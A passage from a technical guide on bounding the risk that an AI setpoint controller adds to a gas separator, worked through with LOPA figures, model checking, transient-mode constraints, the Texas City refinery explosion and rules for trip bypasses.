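| The level loop fails and drains the separator | 0.1 a year | 10⁻¹ |
| The operator doesn't stop the outflow after the alarm | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| The trip doesn't close XV-102 | 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| The relief valve on the low-pressure vessel doesn't open | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result is half the target, so the team would accept this SIL 1 trip. But the multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently and each could prevent the rupture alone. The relief valve's 0.01, for instance, is valid only if the valve is large enough for the full flow of gas.

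### Seventy-five seconds for the operator

The alarm sounds at 30% and the trip acts at 15%, which leaves the operator 75 seconds to respond, or 37.5 with the bypass open. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a "low integrity" safety alarm with an operator's response reduces risk by a factor of up to ten, and plants have to document, test and manage it more strictly than a general alarm. The LOPA team claimed the full factor of ten. However, *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, an article by the consultancy The Petro Solutions, says companies typically require at least 10 to 15 minutes for a response from the control room, and possibly much more if someone has to walk to a valve.

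A paper by Process Improvement Institute (2026) gives an example of an alarm that can get credit. Several spherical tanks feed a vaporizer, and operators have to switch tanks before one runs low. The ordinary level alarm gets no credit because it is part of the cause. A separate alarm from the SIS's level transmitter can get credit if operators act quickly enough, since they have more than 60 minutes to switch.

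No alarm setting would give the separator's operator ten minutes to respond, because at 0.2% a second the level would fall by 120 percentage points in that time, more than the height of the vessel. Without credit for the operator's response, the rupture frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, five times the target. Reducing the trip's PFD from 0.05 to 0.005 would bring the frequency back to 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, but this requires SIL 2, and probably a second shutdown valve or more frequent tests.

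The constraint record for "less level" already gave the operator no credit, so for a while two of the plant's documents contradicted each other. A program can find such contradictions if the LOPA is machine-readable. It only has to flag every credited alarm for which the time between alarm and trip is shorter than the company's minimum.

### What a yearly average hides

The PFD of 0.005 is an average over the time between tests. A trip that has failed unnoticed stays failed until a test or a demand reveals it, so the PFD grows until the next test. In Goteti's approximation, it equals the rate of undetected failures multiplied by the time since the last test. If the separator's trip fails unnoticed at a rate of 0.01 a year and technicians test it every January, the PFD rises from 0 just after one test to 0.01 just before the next. By then, the rupture frequency has reached the target of 10⁻⁵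 a year.

The average PFD can be misleading if an AI controller's demands on the trip cluster in time. Suppose the controller runs near 40% only in December, when gas prices are high. The trip's average PFD in that month is 0.0096, almost twice the figure in the LOPA. Moving the test to November would solve this particular problem.

Postponing the test by a year has a similar effect, raising the PFD to 0.02. E2G warns that overdue tests, and tests that don't exercise the whole loop from sensor to valve, weaken a trip without any visible sign. If each test misses a tenth of the possible failures, the undetected failures accumulate and add 0.01 to the PFD after ten years.

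Multiplying average PFDs can also give the wrong result. Goteti calculates the PFD of two shutdown valves in series as 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But if technicians test both valves on the same day, the two PFDs peak at the same time of year, and the average of their product is about 0.0033, a third higher.

The same applies to the trip and the relief valve. If the relief valve's PFD also climbs from 0 to 0.02 during the year, and technicians test both devices in January, the rupture frequency averages 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year and peaks at twice the target. Testing the relief valve in July instead lowers the average to 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year and halves the peak, without new hardware.

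### The target as a formula

Signal temporal logic can't express the target, because it evaluates one record at a time and a single year either contains a rupture or doesn't. Continuous stochastic logic makes statements about the probability of all possible futures. With time in years, the target is:

P≤0.00001 [ F[0,1] rupture ]

In words, the probability that the vessel ruptures within a year is at most 10⁻⁵. A program called a probabilistic model checker evaluates the formula on a continuous-time Markov chain, a model that consists of states and the rates at which the plant moves between them. As *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) explains, the program can also return the probability itself instead of "true" or "false". Four states are enough for a sketch of the separator:

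```
Trip works         → trip has failed    0.01  a year
Trip works         → shut down          0.1   a year
Trip has failed    → shut down          0.099 a year
Trip has failed    → rupture            0.001 a year
Shut down          → trip works         100   a year
```

The level loop fails 0.1 times a year. If the trip works, the plant shuts down. If the trip fails, the relief valve prevents a rupture in 99 of 100 cases, so the 0.1 splits into 0.099 and 0.001. Repair and restart take three to four days on average.

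If the trip has just passed its test, the probability of a rupture within a year is about 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. This is slightly lower than the LOPA's 5 × 10⁻⁶, mainly because a demand can reveal a failed trip before the next test, and technicians then repair it. The formal method hardly improves on multiplication in such a small model, but it becomes more useful when several trips share a valve, repairs overlap or the order of failures matters.

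The yearly test is awkward to model because it has a fixed date, while a Markov chain of this kind treats every delay as random. Engineers can avoid this problem by evaluating one test interval at a time.

The AI controller is harder to model because nobody knows how often it will cause demands. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey by researchers who develop these methods, describes a suitable alternative, the Markov decision process, in which some transitions are choices rather than chance events. Security researchers use the choices to represent what an attacker might do. Engineers could model the AI the same way, allowing it to choose any setpoint between 40% and 60% at any moment. The model checker then calculates the highest probability of rupture over all possible choices, which is an upper bound for every version of the AI that obeys the constraints.

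Many applications have been published, but few are close to a process plant. Kwiatkowska and colleagues sorted about 400 application papers in the bibliography of PRISM, a widely used model checker, and mention SIL assessment as one use. In an early safety study, researchers compared two airbag designs with the relevant standards and traced the causes of each violation. Other studies cover railway infrastructure, pacemakers and satellites. An earlier survey, *Formal Dependability Modeling and Analysis* (2016), also lists an industrial process control system.

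According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the calculation can be computationally demanding if the probabilities are very low or the model has many components, and a model of a whole plant would have both problems. Their best argument for the effort comes from chip design, where a model checker exposed a flaw in an earlier analysis of a fault-tolerant circuit. Finding a mistake like this is more useful than calculating a probability more precisely.

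### How many demands the AI may cause

The trip and the relief valve both fail in 0.005 × 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻⁵ of demands. Dividing the target of 10⁻⁵ a year by this figure gives a limit of 0.2 demands a year. The level loop already causes 0.1, so the AI may cause at most 0.1, or one every ten years.

This follows an approach that Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, recommend for systems with machine learning. They start from a safety target for the whole system and use an extended HAZOP and fault trees to derive a requirement for the learned component. Extensions of stochastic logic that count events can state the result as a formula:

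R≤0.1 [ C[0,1] ]

Here C counts the demands caused by the AI during one year, and R is their expected number.

The AI's demands need to be included in the same calculation as all the others. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) shows that assessing causes separately can understate the protection required. In its example, a fuel tank can overflow for five reasons, such as a stuck gauge or a wrongly opened valve. The worst of these alone requires a trip with a PFD of 0.017 (SIL 1), but all five together require 0.0046 (SIL 2). If a team gave the separator's AI its own LOPA sheet, 0.2 demands a year would seem acceptable, even though adding the level loop's demands would put the total 50% over the target.

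The budget also depends strongly on the trip's exact PFD, and the SIL alone is too coarse to determine it:

| PFD of the trip (all SIL 2 or at its edge) | Total demands allowed per year | Left for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.008 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.005 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.9 |

The second row is Goteti's figure for a trip with two ordinary valves and a yearly test. It meets SIL 2 with enough margin for an ordinary plant, but the AI could then place only one demand on the trip in 40 years.

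Other causes reduce the AI's budget further. Chambers estimates how often human errors occur by multiplying the chance of an error per operation by the number of operations. For connecting the wrong tank, he uses one error in 200 operations as an illustration, not a recommended value. Suppose operators open the separator's bypass ten times a year and forget to close it one time in 200. With an inflow of only five litres a second, the open bypass drains the vessel even if the level valve closes. These errors add 0.05 demands a year and halve the AI's budget to 0.05. IEC 61511 requires engineers to assume a higher failure rate than that for an ordinary control system, so they would have to meet the budget by restricting the AI rather than relying on it.

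Engineers also need a rule for deciding which demands to attribute to the AI. One option is to replay each disturbance in a simple model of the level, using the old setpoint of 50%. If the modeled level stays above 15%, they attribute the demand to the AI. The 26-point drop would count because it reaches the trip from 40% but not from 50%.

### Thirty years without a demand

If the AI causes 0.1 demands a year at random times, the probability of none in t years is e^(−0.1t), which falls to 5% after 30 years. Thirty years of operation without such a demand would therefore show with 95% confidence that the AI meets its budget. A single demand would extend the required trial to about 47 years.

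Demonstrating the rupture target of 10⁻⁵ in the same way would take 300,000 years, so engineers can only support it indirectly, by combining evidence about the demands, the trip and the relief valve.

Pooling data from 30 plants with the same AI could provide 30 years of operation in one year. But the result applies to the average plant, and one of the 30 could be much worse than the rest. That plant would have contributed only one year without a demand, which is still compatible with about three demands a year. Plants in the same region also share weather. If the AI fails only in an exceptionally cold winter, one mild winter at 30 plants is little better evidence than one at a single plant.

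A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant covers 30 years in 11 days. It is useful for estimating how often demands occur, but much less useful for the rupture frequency, because the simulated trip and relief valve fail only at the rates someone has entered into the model.

The simulated disturbances also have to occur as often as the real ones. Suppose the AI has a budget of 0.1 demands a year and causes a demand in one of every 1,000 inflow surges. In a simulation with ten surges a year, it causes 0.01 demands a year, well within its budget. If the real plant has 200 surges a year, the AI causes 0.2 demands a year, twice its budget. Dong and colleagues therefore weight their test results by an operational profile, a description of how often each condition occurs in use. They developed their method for programs that sort inputs into categories and tried it on simulated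 underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Engineers would have to adapt it for a controller that chooses setpoints.

Strictly speaking, each new version of the AI starts with no operating experience. A vendor with 30 plants and an update every six months would collect only 15 plant-years of experience with each version. Engineers could assume that a small update leaves the demand rate unchanged, but they have little basis for judging which changes to a neural network are small.

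The argument is better based on the constraints, which stay the same when the software changes. In the worst case they allow, the AI keeps the setpoint at 40% all year. It then adds a demand whenever a disturbance lowers the level by 25 to 35 points, because the same disturbance would not have reached the trip from 50%. In old records with a setpoint of 50%, these disturbances would have lowered the level to between 15% and 25%. If 30 years of records contain none, they demonstrate at 95% confidence, before the AI starts running, that it will meet its budget of 0.1 demands per year.

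This argument assumes that the plant still behaves as it did 30 years ago and that the AI doesn't create new disturbances, for example by wearing out the level valve. Many plants will also have shorter records. With 15 years of data, the best possible result is 0.2 demands a year, so the engineers should keep the AI's setpoint at 50% or higher until they have better evidence.

### One transmitter for the controller and the trip

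All these calculations assume that the trip's failures have nothing to do with the event that creates the demand. That is no longer true if the trip shares LT-101 with the level loop, because one stuck reading can then drain the vessel and disable the trip. Goteti's example has transmitters failing unnoticed at 0.01 a year. With only the relief valve left, the result is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ ruptures a year

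This is ten times the target. A LOPA that simply multiplied the PFDs would still give 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of about 20. Even if half of the stuck readings made the loop close the valve and so were harmless, the result would be five times the target.

The mistake is common. After a petrol tank overflowed and caused a huge explosion at Britain's Buncefield fuel terminal in 2005, operators of similar sites sent LOPAs to the regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 of them in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill of fuel storage tanks*. Many failed to show that the layers were independent, and often several layers seemed to use the same level device or logic controller. One LOPA counted tank level monitoring both as a cause of overfilling and as protection against it.

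Separate transmitters reduce the problem but don't remove it, since water in the liquid or a wrong calibration can affect both. If one in 20 transmitter failures disables LT-101 and LT-102 together, this happens 0.0005 times a year. Only the relief valve is then left to prevent a rupture, so these failures add 5 × 10⁻⁶ ruptures a year. The total then reaches the target even if the AI causes no demands, so the AI's budget is zero. Using a different type of level instrument for the trip would probably restore much of that budget.

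A model checker handles such failures correctly if the model contains a direct transition from "trip works" to "vessel draining and trip failed", but it can't detect that this transition is missing. Searching the plant's graph for transmitters that serve both a control loop and a trip finds shared hardware more reliably, though it won't reveal water in the liquid.

### Conventions in place of measurements

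An experienced safety engineer might object to deriving probabilistic requirements from a LOPA, because its inputs are mostly conventions and a formal proof inherits their errors while making them look more exact. The review of Buncefield-type LOPAs by Chambers and colleagues strongly supports this objection. They found that most studies used the standard's PFD of 0.1 for gauges and for operators without justifying it, and they describe the value as unsupported by evidence. Where studies used failure databases, the data probably came from similar but different equipment.

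The totals for all initiating events ranged from about 0.0002 to almost 12 a year. Differences in the sites' size and in how they received fuel hardly explain a factor of 50,000. Part of the spread seems to come from the teams' methods. Some teams broke an event into several steps, assumed the steps fail independently and multiplied their probabilities, which can produce unrealistically low frequencies.

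The separator's result is just as sensitive. If the loop's failure rate and the PFDs of the trip and the relief valve are each too low by a factor of three, the true rupture frequency is 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ a year. If each is too high by the same factor, it is 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The difference between the LOPA's 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the Markov model's 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ is negligible compared with this range.

The objection is right about the final number, but a proof can be useful without it. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe uncertain Markov models, which accept ranges instead of single values and can provide bounds on the result. The proof then shows that if the loop fails at most 0.1 times a year, the trip's PFD is at most 0.005 and the relief valve's is at most 0.01, then the rupture frequency is at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Plant staff can check these conditions against failure records and test results, and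 repeat the calculation if one turns out to be wrong.

Sensitivity ranges also show which errors matter. Without the AI, each of the three inputs can double on its own before the separator exceeds its target. Once the AI uses its full budget, none of them can increase at all, so it would be unwise to give the AI the whole 0.1. Only one of the 15 LOPAs in the review included a sensitivity study, and it varied a single input.

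An AI that causes as many demands as the level loop doubles the rupture frequency, whatever the PFDs of the trip and the relief valve. Engineers could therefore avoid relying on the uncertain PFDs by limiting the AI to a fraction of the existing demands, such as a tenth, which for the separator would be 0.01 demands a year. Demonstrating that rate would take 300 years without a demand, so in practice the engineers would have to keep the setpoint at 50% or higher, where the AI adds hardly any demands, and give up the profit from running at 40%.

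## Writing constraints for startup, shutdown and other transients

The separator's constraints assume that it is already running. After a maintenance shutdown it is empty, so the requirement that the level stay at or above 30% fails immediately, whatever the AI controller does. Engineers call startups, shutdowns and other changes between operating states "transients". Some limits for steady running, like this one, can't be met during a transient. Others can be met but aren't enough. For example, a maximum temperature doesn't limit how fast a cold vessel may heat up.

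### Filling an empty separator

The low-level trip has the same problem. The level reads 0%, so the trip holds XV-102 closed and can't be reset until the level reaches 25%. If the plant's startup procedure needs XV-102 open earlier, so that liquid fills the pipe below it gently rather than at full pressure, the SIS has to inhibit the trip while the vessel fills. Some other equipment can't start without an inhibit. For example, a pump that trips on low discharge pressure could never start, because the pressure is zero until the pump runs.

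With the outlet closed, the usual inflow of five litres a second raises the level by 6% a minute:

| Time since the feed started | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | The trip inhibit begins; LV-101 is closed |
| 2 min 30 s | 15% | The level passes the trip point |
| 4 min 10 s | 25% | The trip inhibit ends |
| 5 min | 30% | LV-101 may open |
| 6 min 40 s | 40% | The level enters the target range |
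| 10 min | Any | The inhibit ends even if the level is still low |

The procedure might tell operators to keep the drain valve, LV-101, closed until the level reaches 30%. With U for the valve's commanded opening, a literal translation is U = 0 W L ≥ 30, where W is "weak until". But this formula releases the valve for good once the level has touched 30%. If the valve then opened wide and the feed stopped, the vessel could drain completely without a violation. A safer version applies throughout the startup:

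G ( ( startup and L < 30 ) → U = 0 )

An empty vessel also has no liquid to hold the gas back. If LV-101 opened at full pressure, gas would reach the low-pressure vessel immediately instead of after 225 seconds, and the trip would not act. The inhibit therefore needs a pressure limit too. Suppose the low-pressure vessel withstands 6 bar. With I for the inhibit, c for the seconds since it began and P1 for the separator's pressure in bar:

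G ( I → ( T < 25 and c ≤ 600 and P1 ≤ 5 ) )

If the feed fails and the level is stuck at 12%, the inhibit ends after ten minutes and the trip closes XV-102, so the startup fails safely. Once the inhibit has ended, it must stay off until the next startup, and briefly closing the feed valve must not restart the timer. The SIS should apply all these conditions with its own transmitters and timer, which the AI controller cannot change.

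Shutdown also needs an inhibit, because the trip would otherwise close XV-102 with 0.75 cubic metres of liquid still in the vessel. The same formula works, perhaps with a longer time limit. The operators have to lower the pressure to 5 bar before they drain the last quarter of the vessel.

### Modes defined by measurements

A program must determine which constraints apply at the moment. The simplest solution is a switch that an operator sets to "startup" or "normal". But if the operator forgets to set it to "normal", the plant runs without its 30% limit, possibly for weeks.

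Measurements are better evidence of the operating mode, but a careless definition can make a constraint impossible to violate. Suppose "startup" means that the level is below 30% and "normal" means that it is 30% or higher. If the level valve sticks open and the level falls to 29%, the plant is in startup by definition and the normal limit no longer applies. The constraint "in normal mode, the level is at least 30%" is therefore still satisfied.

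The mode therefore has to depend on what happened before. A state machine does this with a fixed set of states and a condition, called a guard, for each move between them:

```
Stopped             → Filling    feed valve opens, LV-101 closed
Filling             → Settling   L ≥ 30
Settling            → Normal     L ≥ 40 for 60 seconds
Filling or Settling → Stopped    10 minutes without reaching Normal
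Normal              → Emptying   feed valve closed, P1 ≤ 5
Emptying            → Stopped    L < 5
```

"Startup" in the valve constraint covers Filling and Settling. If the inflow stops during normal running, the pressure stays high, so the state machine remains in Normal and the 30% limit still applies. The handover happens at 40% because, if it happened at 30%, waves would violate the normal limit as soon as it took effect.

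Separate definitions for each mode can leave gaps, where no constraints apply, or overlap, where two sets apply and may conflict. A state machine is always in exactly one state, but its guards can have similar faults. Two guards may become true at the same time, so the engineer has to give one priority, preferably the one that leads to Stopped. The guards may also all stay false. Without the ten-minute limit, for example, a level stuck at 35% would keep the machine in Settling forever.

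Engineers can look for both faults by listing the combinations of conditions. The feed valve is open or closed, the pressure is above 5 bar or not, and the level is in one of four bands, which gives 16 cases for each state. Adding the trip as a further condition reveals a gap in the machine above. If the trip acts during normal running, XV-102 closes, but the machine stays in Normal and the AI may still move the setpoint. The list needs another line that moves the machine from any state to Stopped when the trip acts.

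### Applying guide words to a procedure

A procedural HAZOP examines the steps of a procedure instead of a section of the plant. *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (Ebrahim and Luna, 2013) describes a review in which the team considers what happens if each step is late, missing or out of order. *Tame Your Transient Operations*, an article in Chemical Processing by two ExxonMobil engineers, describes a more elaborate version with 20 guide words, including "who", "what", "when" and "how long". The team first discards sequences of steps in which a mistake could not have serious consequences, then examines the others step by step. The engineers recommend including two operators, preferably from different shifts, who know how people actually carry out the work. By late 2008, ExxonMobil had about 1,200 findings from 27 such studies.

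For the separator, the results could look like this:

| Step | Guide word | Deviation | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close LV-101 and the bypass valve HV-103 | Missing | HV-103 stays open, and liquid drains as fast as it arrives | The feed stops if the level is below 10% after 2.5 minutes |
| Open the feed valve | When | LV-101 is still open | The feed valve opens only if LV-101 is closed |
| Inhibit the trip | How long | The inhibit continues after filling | The inhibit ends at 25% or after ten minutes |
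| Switch the level loop to automatic at 30% | Late | LV-101 stays closed and the vessel overfills | The loop is in automatic before the level reaches 60% |

The engineer turns the procedure into a state machine by making each stage a state and the condition for starting the next stage a guard. Each dangerous deviation becomes a constraint or a transition to Stopped. The guide word "Who" can't be translated this way because it covers whether a step has enough people and whether they know their roles, and no plant signal shows either.

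Once the state machine exists, a program can search it for dangerous sequences. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Automation Systems* (Huck, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) does this for a workstation shared by a person and a robot. A laser scanner stops the robot when the person comes near, but an override mode disables this stop so that the person can inspect the work. The researchers defined the unsafe state as a person being in the workspace while the robot runs. The program searched for every way to reach that state and found 22 sequences of human actions that do so within ten events. In one of them, the person starts the robot in override mode, fetches a part and carries it to the running robot.

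A trip inhibit resembles this override. For the separator, the engineer would mark "trip inhibited, LV-101 open, pressure above 5 bar" as unsafe and search for ways to reach that state. The researchers left durations out of their state machine so that the search would include every possible order of events, then checked the timing of the results in a simulation. The timing check would matter even more for a plant, because many of its constraints are about time.

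### Limits on rates of change

The trip inhibit ends when the pressure passes 5 bar, but XV-102 can take 15 seconds to close. The pressure must not reach 6 bar in that time, so it has to rise by less than 1 bar in any 15 seconds. A limit of half that leaves some margin:

G ( P1(t) − P1(t − 15) ≤ 0.5 )

A limit of 2 bar in any minute caps the average rate at 2 bar per minute but would still allow the pressure to jump from 5 to 7 bar in a second. The time window therefore has to match the response time of the equipment that the limit protects.

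Heating is slower, so its rate is hard to measure over a short window. A limit of 28 °C an hour is less than half a degree a minute, which may be no more than the sensor noise. But a limit of 28 °C in any hour would, on its own, allow the whole rise within a few minutes. Adding a second limit, such as 5 °C in any ten minutes, prevents this without reacting to noise.

Cooling needs its own limit because uneven cooling stresses metal. Lowering the pressure can also cool the equipment, since expanding gas usually gets colder, and a fast release may chill the steel below its minimum safe temperature. An AI controller that lowers the pressure must therefore also satisfy a temperature constraint.

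### How many accidents happen in transients

According to Chemical Processing, a typical refinery or petrochemical site spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet more than 50% of process safety incidents happen during them. If the shares were exactly 10% and 50%, an hour of transient operation would be nine times as likely to include an incident as an hour of normal operation.

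The article defines transient operations very broadly. It includes planned but infrequent work, such as startups and running with a major pump out of service, and unplanned events, such as emergency responses. It also lists "a loss-of-containment event", which describes most serious process accidents. *Understanding and managing the risk during transient operations* (Vaughen, 2020) defines them more narrowly as the time when the process is in transition between one operating state and another, which would exclude a month of running without the spare pump.

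The 50% share comes from Duguid's incident analyses of 1998. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* attributes the figure to a 2010 study, which is the ExxonMobil engineers' article. LNS Research's *Why 10% of Your Operations Cause 50% of Your Safety Incidents* considers the figure essentially correct but concedes that updated data to validate it are not readily available. Ebrahim and Luna give about 65% for startup and shutdown.

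The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, concluded from loss data published in 1992 that incidents happen five times as often during startup as during normal running. In 1996 the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its own operations and found incidents ten times as likely during startup. All these data are old, but they consistently show that transients are far more dangerous than their short duration suggests.

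### The Texas City startup

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre distillation tower after a month of maintenance. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without removing any. The tower overflowed, its relief valves opened, and liquid shot out of a stack that vented to the open air. The vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

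The crew exceeded several documented limits. The procedure required a level reading of 50%, but the night shift filled the tower to 99%. It also required the level valve to be in automatic, but the day operator kept it closed. The heated liquid returning to the tower was supposed to warm to 275 °F (135 °C) at no more than 50 °F an hour. It reached 307 °F, and for three hours it warmed by an average of 73 °F an hour.

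The report converts the limit of 50 °F an hour to 10 °C, using the conversion for a temperature reading instead of a temperature change. A rise of 50 °F is a rise of about 28 °C, so an engineer who copied the metric figure into a constraint would make it almost three times too strict.

The level transmitter covered only a span of 1.5 metres near the bottom of the tower. Above that it could not show the level at all, and on that day it was also wrongly calibrated, so its reading fell while the tower filled:

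| Time | Reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

A separate high-level alarm failed, and years of dirt had made the sight glass unreadable. BP's table of safe operating limits had no upper limit for the tower's level, so a specification translated from that table would have had none either. The tower also had no automatic trip on high level.

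Other constraints can be tested against the recorded data:

| Constraint | Result on 23 March |
|---|---|
| The level reading stays at or below the 72% alarm | Violated throughout the day shift's startup |
| The temperature rises by at most 28 °C an hour | Violated, but slower heating would not have stopped the filling |
| Liquid flows out within 30 minutes of the feed starting | Satisfied, because the flow meter showed an outflow that didn't exist |
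| The level valve is in automatic while feed enters | Violated from the start |
| The level reading agrees with inflow minus outflow to within 3 m | Violated after about 20 minutes |

The last constraint is the most convincing because it would have worked despite two faulty instruments. The feed was 20,000 barrels a day, and the false outflow reading was about 4,100. In a tower of this size, that difference would raise the level by roughly nine metres an hour, but the transmitter showed the level falling. A program that stopped the feed when the calculated and measured levels differed by three metres would have acted more than two hours before the overflow. The operators had no such calculation, and their control system showed inflow and outflow on different screens.

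The 72% limit would also have worked, but only if a program had enforced it, because the operators had learned to ignore the alarm at that value. They deliberately kept the level high because it swung widely during startup, and too low a level could shut down or damage the furnace. The level stayed within the transmitter's range and the pressure within its alarm limit in only one of the last 19 startups. A program that enforced the written procedure might have interrupted nearly every startup, and the staff would probably have switched it off.

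Engineers should test startup constraints against records of past startups before using the constraints. If 18 of 19 records violate a constraint, the constraint may be wrong, or those 18 startups may have been unsafe without causing an accident. Engineers have to find out which is true before they change the constraint.

### Operators or written constraints

The easiest policy is to use the AI controller only in normal mode and return control to people for everything else. This is sensible because plants start up so rarely that a trained controller has few examples to learn from, and those examples may be bad, as at Texas City, where an AI that imitated past startups would have learned to overfill the tower.

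But handing control back gives operators the hardest work when they are least prepared for it. Chemical Processing notes that operators are already less familiar with unusual tasks because plants are more reliable and run longer between maintenance shutdowns, even without an AI eroding their everyday practice. The operator at the controls in Texas City had done four startups in five years. BP expected operators to spend five hours a year reviewing startup and shutdown procedures, and the unit had no simulator. He had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour shifts and was also responsible for two other units. BP estimated that running all three units normally took 10.5 hours of each shift.

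Specifying the transients takes a lot of work, and the result can have the same omissions as the operating procedure it is based on. The Texas City procedure assumed one continuous startup, but the night shift began the startup, stopped, and left the day shift a partly filled tower with little explanation. A state machine written from that procedure would have had no state for an interrupted startup.

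The two policies can be combined, because constraints can be written for a startup without having the AI run it. Operators can carry out the steps while a program checks their commands and the plant's response, including the balance between inflow and outflow. This seems the better choice for the separator. The AI's setpoint stays at 50% until the machine reaches Normal, and the operators practise each startup with a safeguard that isn't affected by fatigue. They should also practise on a simulator between startups.

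Unplanned upsets are harder, because the AI may give up control just as the alarms begin. At the separator, an operator has only 75 seconds between the alarm and the trip. The AI should therefore hand control to the conventional level loop, which takes over immediately with a setpoint of 50% and leaves the operator free to find the cause.

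## Tying the constraints to the actual state of the plant

The separator's main constraint on the AI controller is G ( H[0,600] A → L ≥ 30 ), where A means that the level valve LV-101 follows its command, the hand valve HV-103 is closed, and the transmitter LT-101 reads within two points of the actual level. If somebody opens HV-103, A becomes false, and the formula then holds whatever the AI does. A running plant therefore also needs a rule for when A is false.

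Engineers can close the gap by giving every assumption a status signal and a fallback. The status can be true, false or unknown, and the AI should treat "unknown" as "false". If the data link from the SIS fails, for example, the AI must behave as if the trip were out of service. For the separator, the list could look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | What the AI may do if it is false or unknown |
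|---|---|---|
| The trip is armed | Bypass status from the SIS | Nothing; the level loop holds a fixed setpoint under stricter limits |
| XV-102 closes in time | Date and closing time of the last test | Choose setpoints from 50% to 60% only |
| LT-101 reads correctly | Comparison with LT-102 and with the flows | Nothing; LV-101 closes and operators cut the feed |
| LV-101 follows its command | Measured valve position | Nothing; an operator takes over and can close XV-102 |
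| HV-103 is closed | Permits, inspections and a liquid balance | Choose setpoints from 50% to 60% until an operator has checked the valve |
| The relief valve can open | Position switch on the isolation valve below it | Nothing; the plant shuts down if the trip is also out of service |

The right fallback depends on what has failed. Handing control to the level loop does not help when LT-101 is wrong, because the loop uses the same transmitter. The loop could use LT-102 instead, but the controller and the trip would then share a transmitter, which would raise the rupture frequency to ten times the target. Closing LV-101 is safer, although at the usual feed rate the level then rises from 50% to the gas outlet in less than seven minutes.

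### What a bypass costs

Technicians bypass a trip so that they can test or repair it while the plant runs. Without its trip, the separator has only the relief valve to prevent a rupture after the level loop fails:

0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻³ ruptures a year

This rate is a hundred times the target of 10⁻⁵ a year. An eight-hour shift at this rate adds about 9 × 10⁻⁷. Normal operation uses half of the yearly target, so 44 hours of bypass, or about five and a half such shifts, use up the other half. The AI's budget of 0.1 demands a year comes out of the same half, so any hours of bypass reduce what is left for the AI.

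The effects of bypassing different devices on risk also multiply. If somebody has isolated the relief valve as well, every failure of the level loop can burst the vessel, and a single shift in this state adds 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk, nine times the yearly target. The constraint set should therefore forbid this combination, even if each bypass has its own approval.

IEC 61511 already requires something close to a temporary constraint set. Schneider Electric's *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?* reproduces the relevant clauses, which require a plant to apply compensating measures during a bypass, with limits on the bypass's duration and on process parameters. The standard doesn't specify values for these limits, so the plant must set them.

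Suppose LT-102 has failed and technicians need to replace it. They bypass only its input, so the shutdown button in the control room still closes XV-102. An operator could replace the trip if there were enough time, but the LOPA gives no credit for a response in 75 seconds. The following measures provide more time:

- The level loop holds 60%, and the low alarm on LT-101 moves from 30% to 45%.
- A mechanical stop keeps LV-101 from opening beyond 30%, which limits the outflow to three litres a second. A limit in software wouldn't be enough, because the control system may be what fails.
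- The feed falls to 2.5 litres a second, half its usual value.
- An operator locks HV-103 closed.

Between 45% and 5% the vessel holds 2,000 litres, which now take 11 minutes to drain. If the outlet closes instead, the level takes ten minutes to rise from 60% to 90%. An operator with this much time can reasonably get the usual PFD of 0.1. However, the alarm can't sound if LT-101 itself is stuck. If stuck readings account for 0.01 of the loop's 0.1 failures a year, the rupture frequency is:

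( 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 ) × 0.01 = 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year

The time limit then depends on how much risk the site accepts for one bypass. A tenth of the yearly target, 10⁻⁶, gives these limits:

| Conditions while the trip is out of service | Ruptures per year | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 10⁻³ | 8.8 hours |
| Higher level, lower flow, operator at the button | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 46 hours |
| Separator pressure at or below 5 bar | None from gas breakthrough, since the low-pressure vessel withstands 6 bar | None from this hazard |

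With Z for "the trip is in bypass" and z for the hours since the bypass began, the constraint for the second row is:

G ( Z → ( S = 60 and feed ≤ 2.5 and z ≤ 46 ) )

The AI has no freedom to act at this vessel until the trip is back in service. After 46 hours, the operators have to lower the pressure or shut down. The formula doesn't cover the mechanical stop or the lock on HV-103, so someone has to confirm both before the SIS accepts the bypass.

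Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes how Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, handles the same problem. Every bypass may last up to 60 hours, or five shifts, with risk controls in place, and a longer one needs further authorisation. At the separator, 60 hours in normal operation would add 6.8 × 10⁻⁶, more than the half that was left. A single site-wide limit is easy to remember, but it is too long for some trips and needlessly short for others.

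Two of the refinery's other rules would suit any plant with an AI controller. Operators must confirm from other evidence that an instrument has failed before they bypass it, since the trip may be responding to a real hazard. They may never use a bypass during an upset whose cause they don't know. An AI program's diagnosis that a transmitter is "probably faulty" shouldn't count as confirmation, particularly if the program bases it on the same readings.

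### Constraints evaluated on false readings

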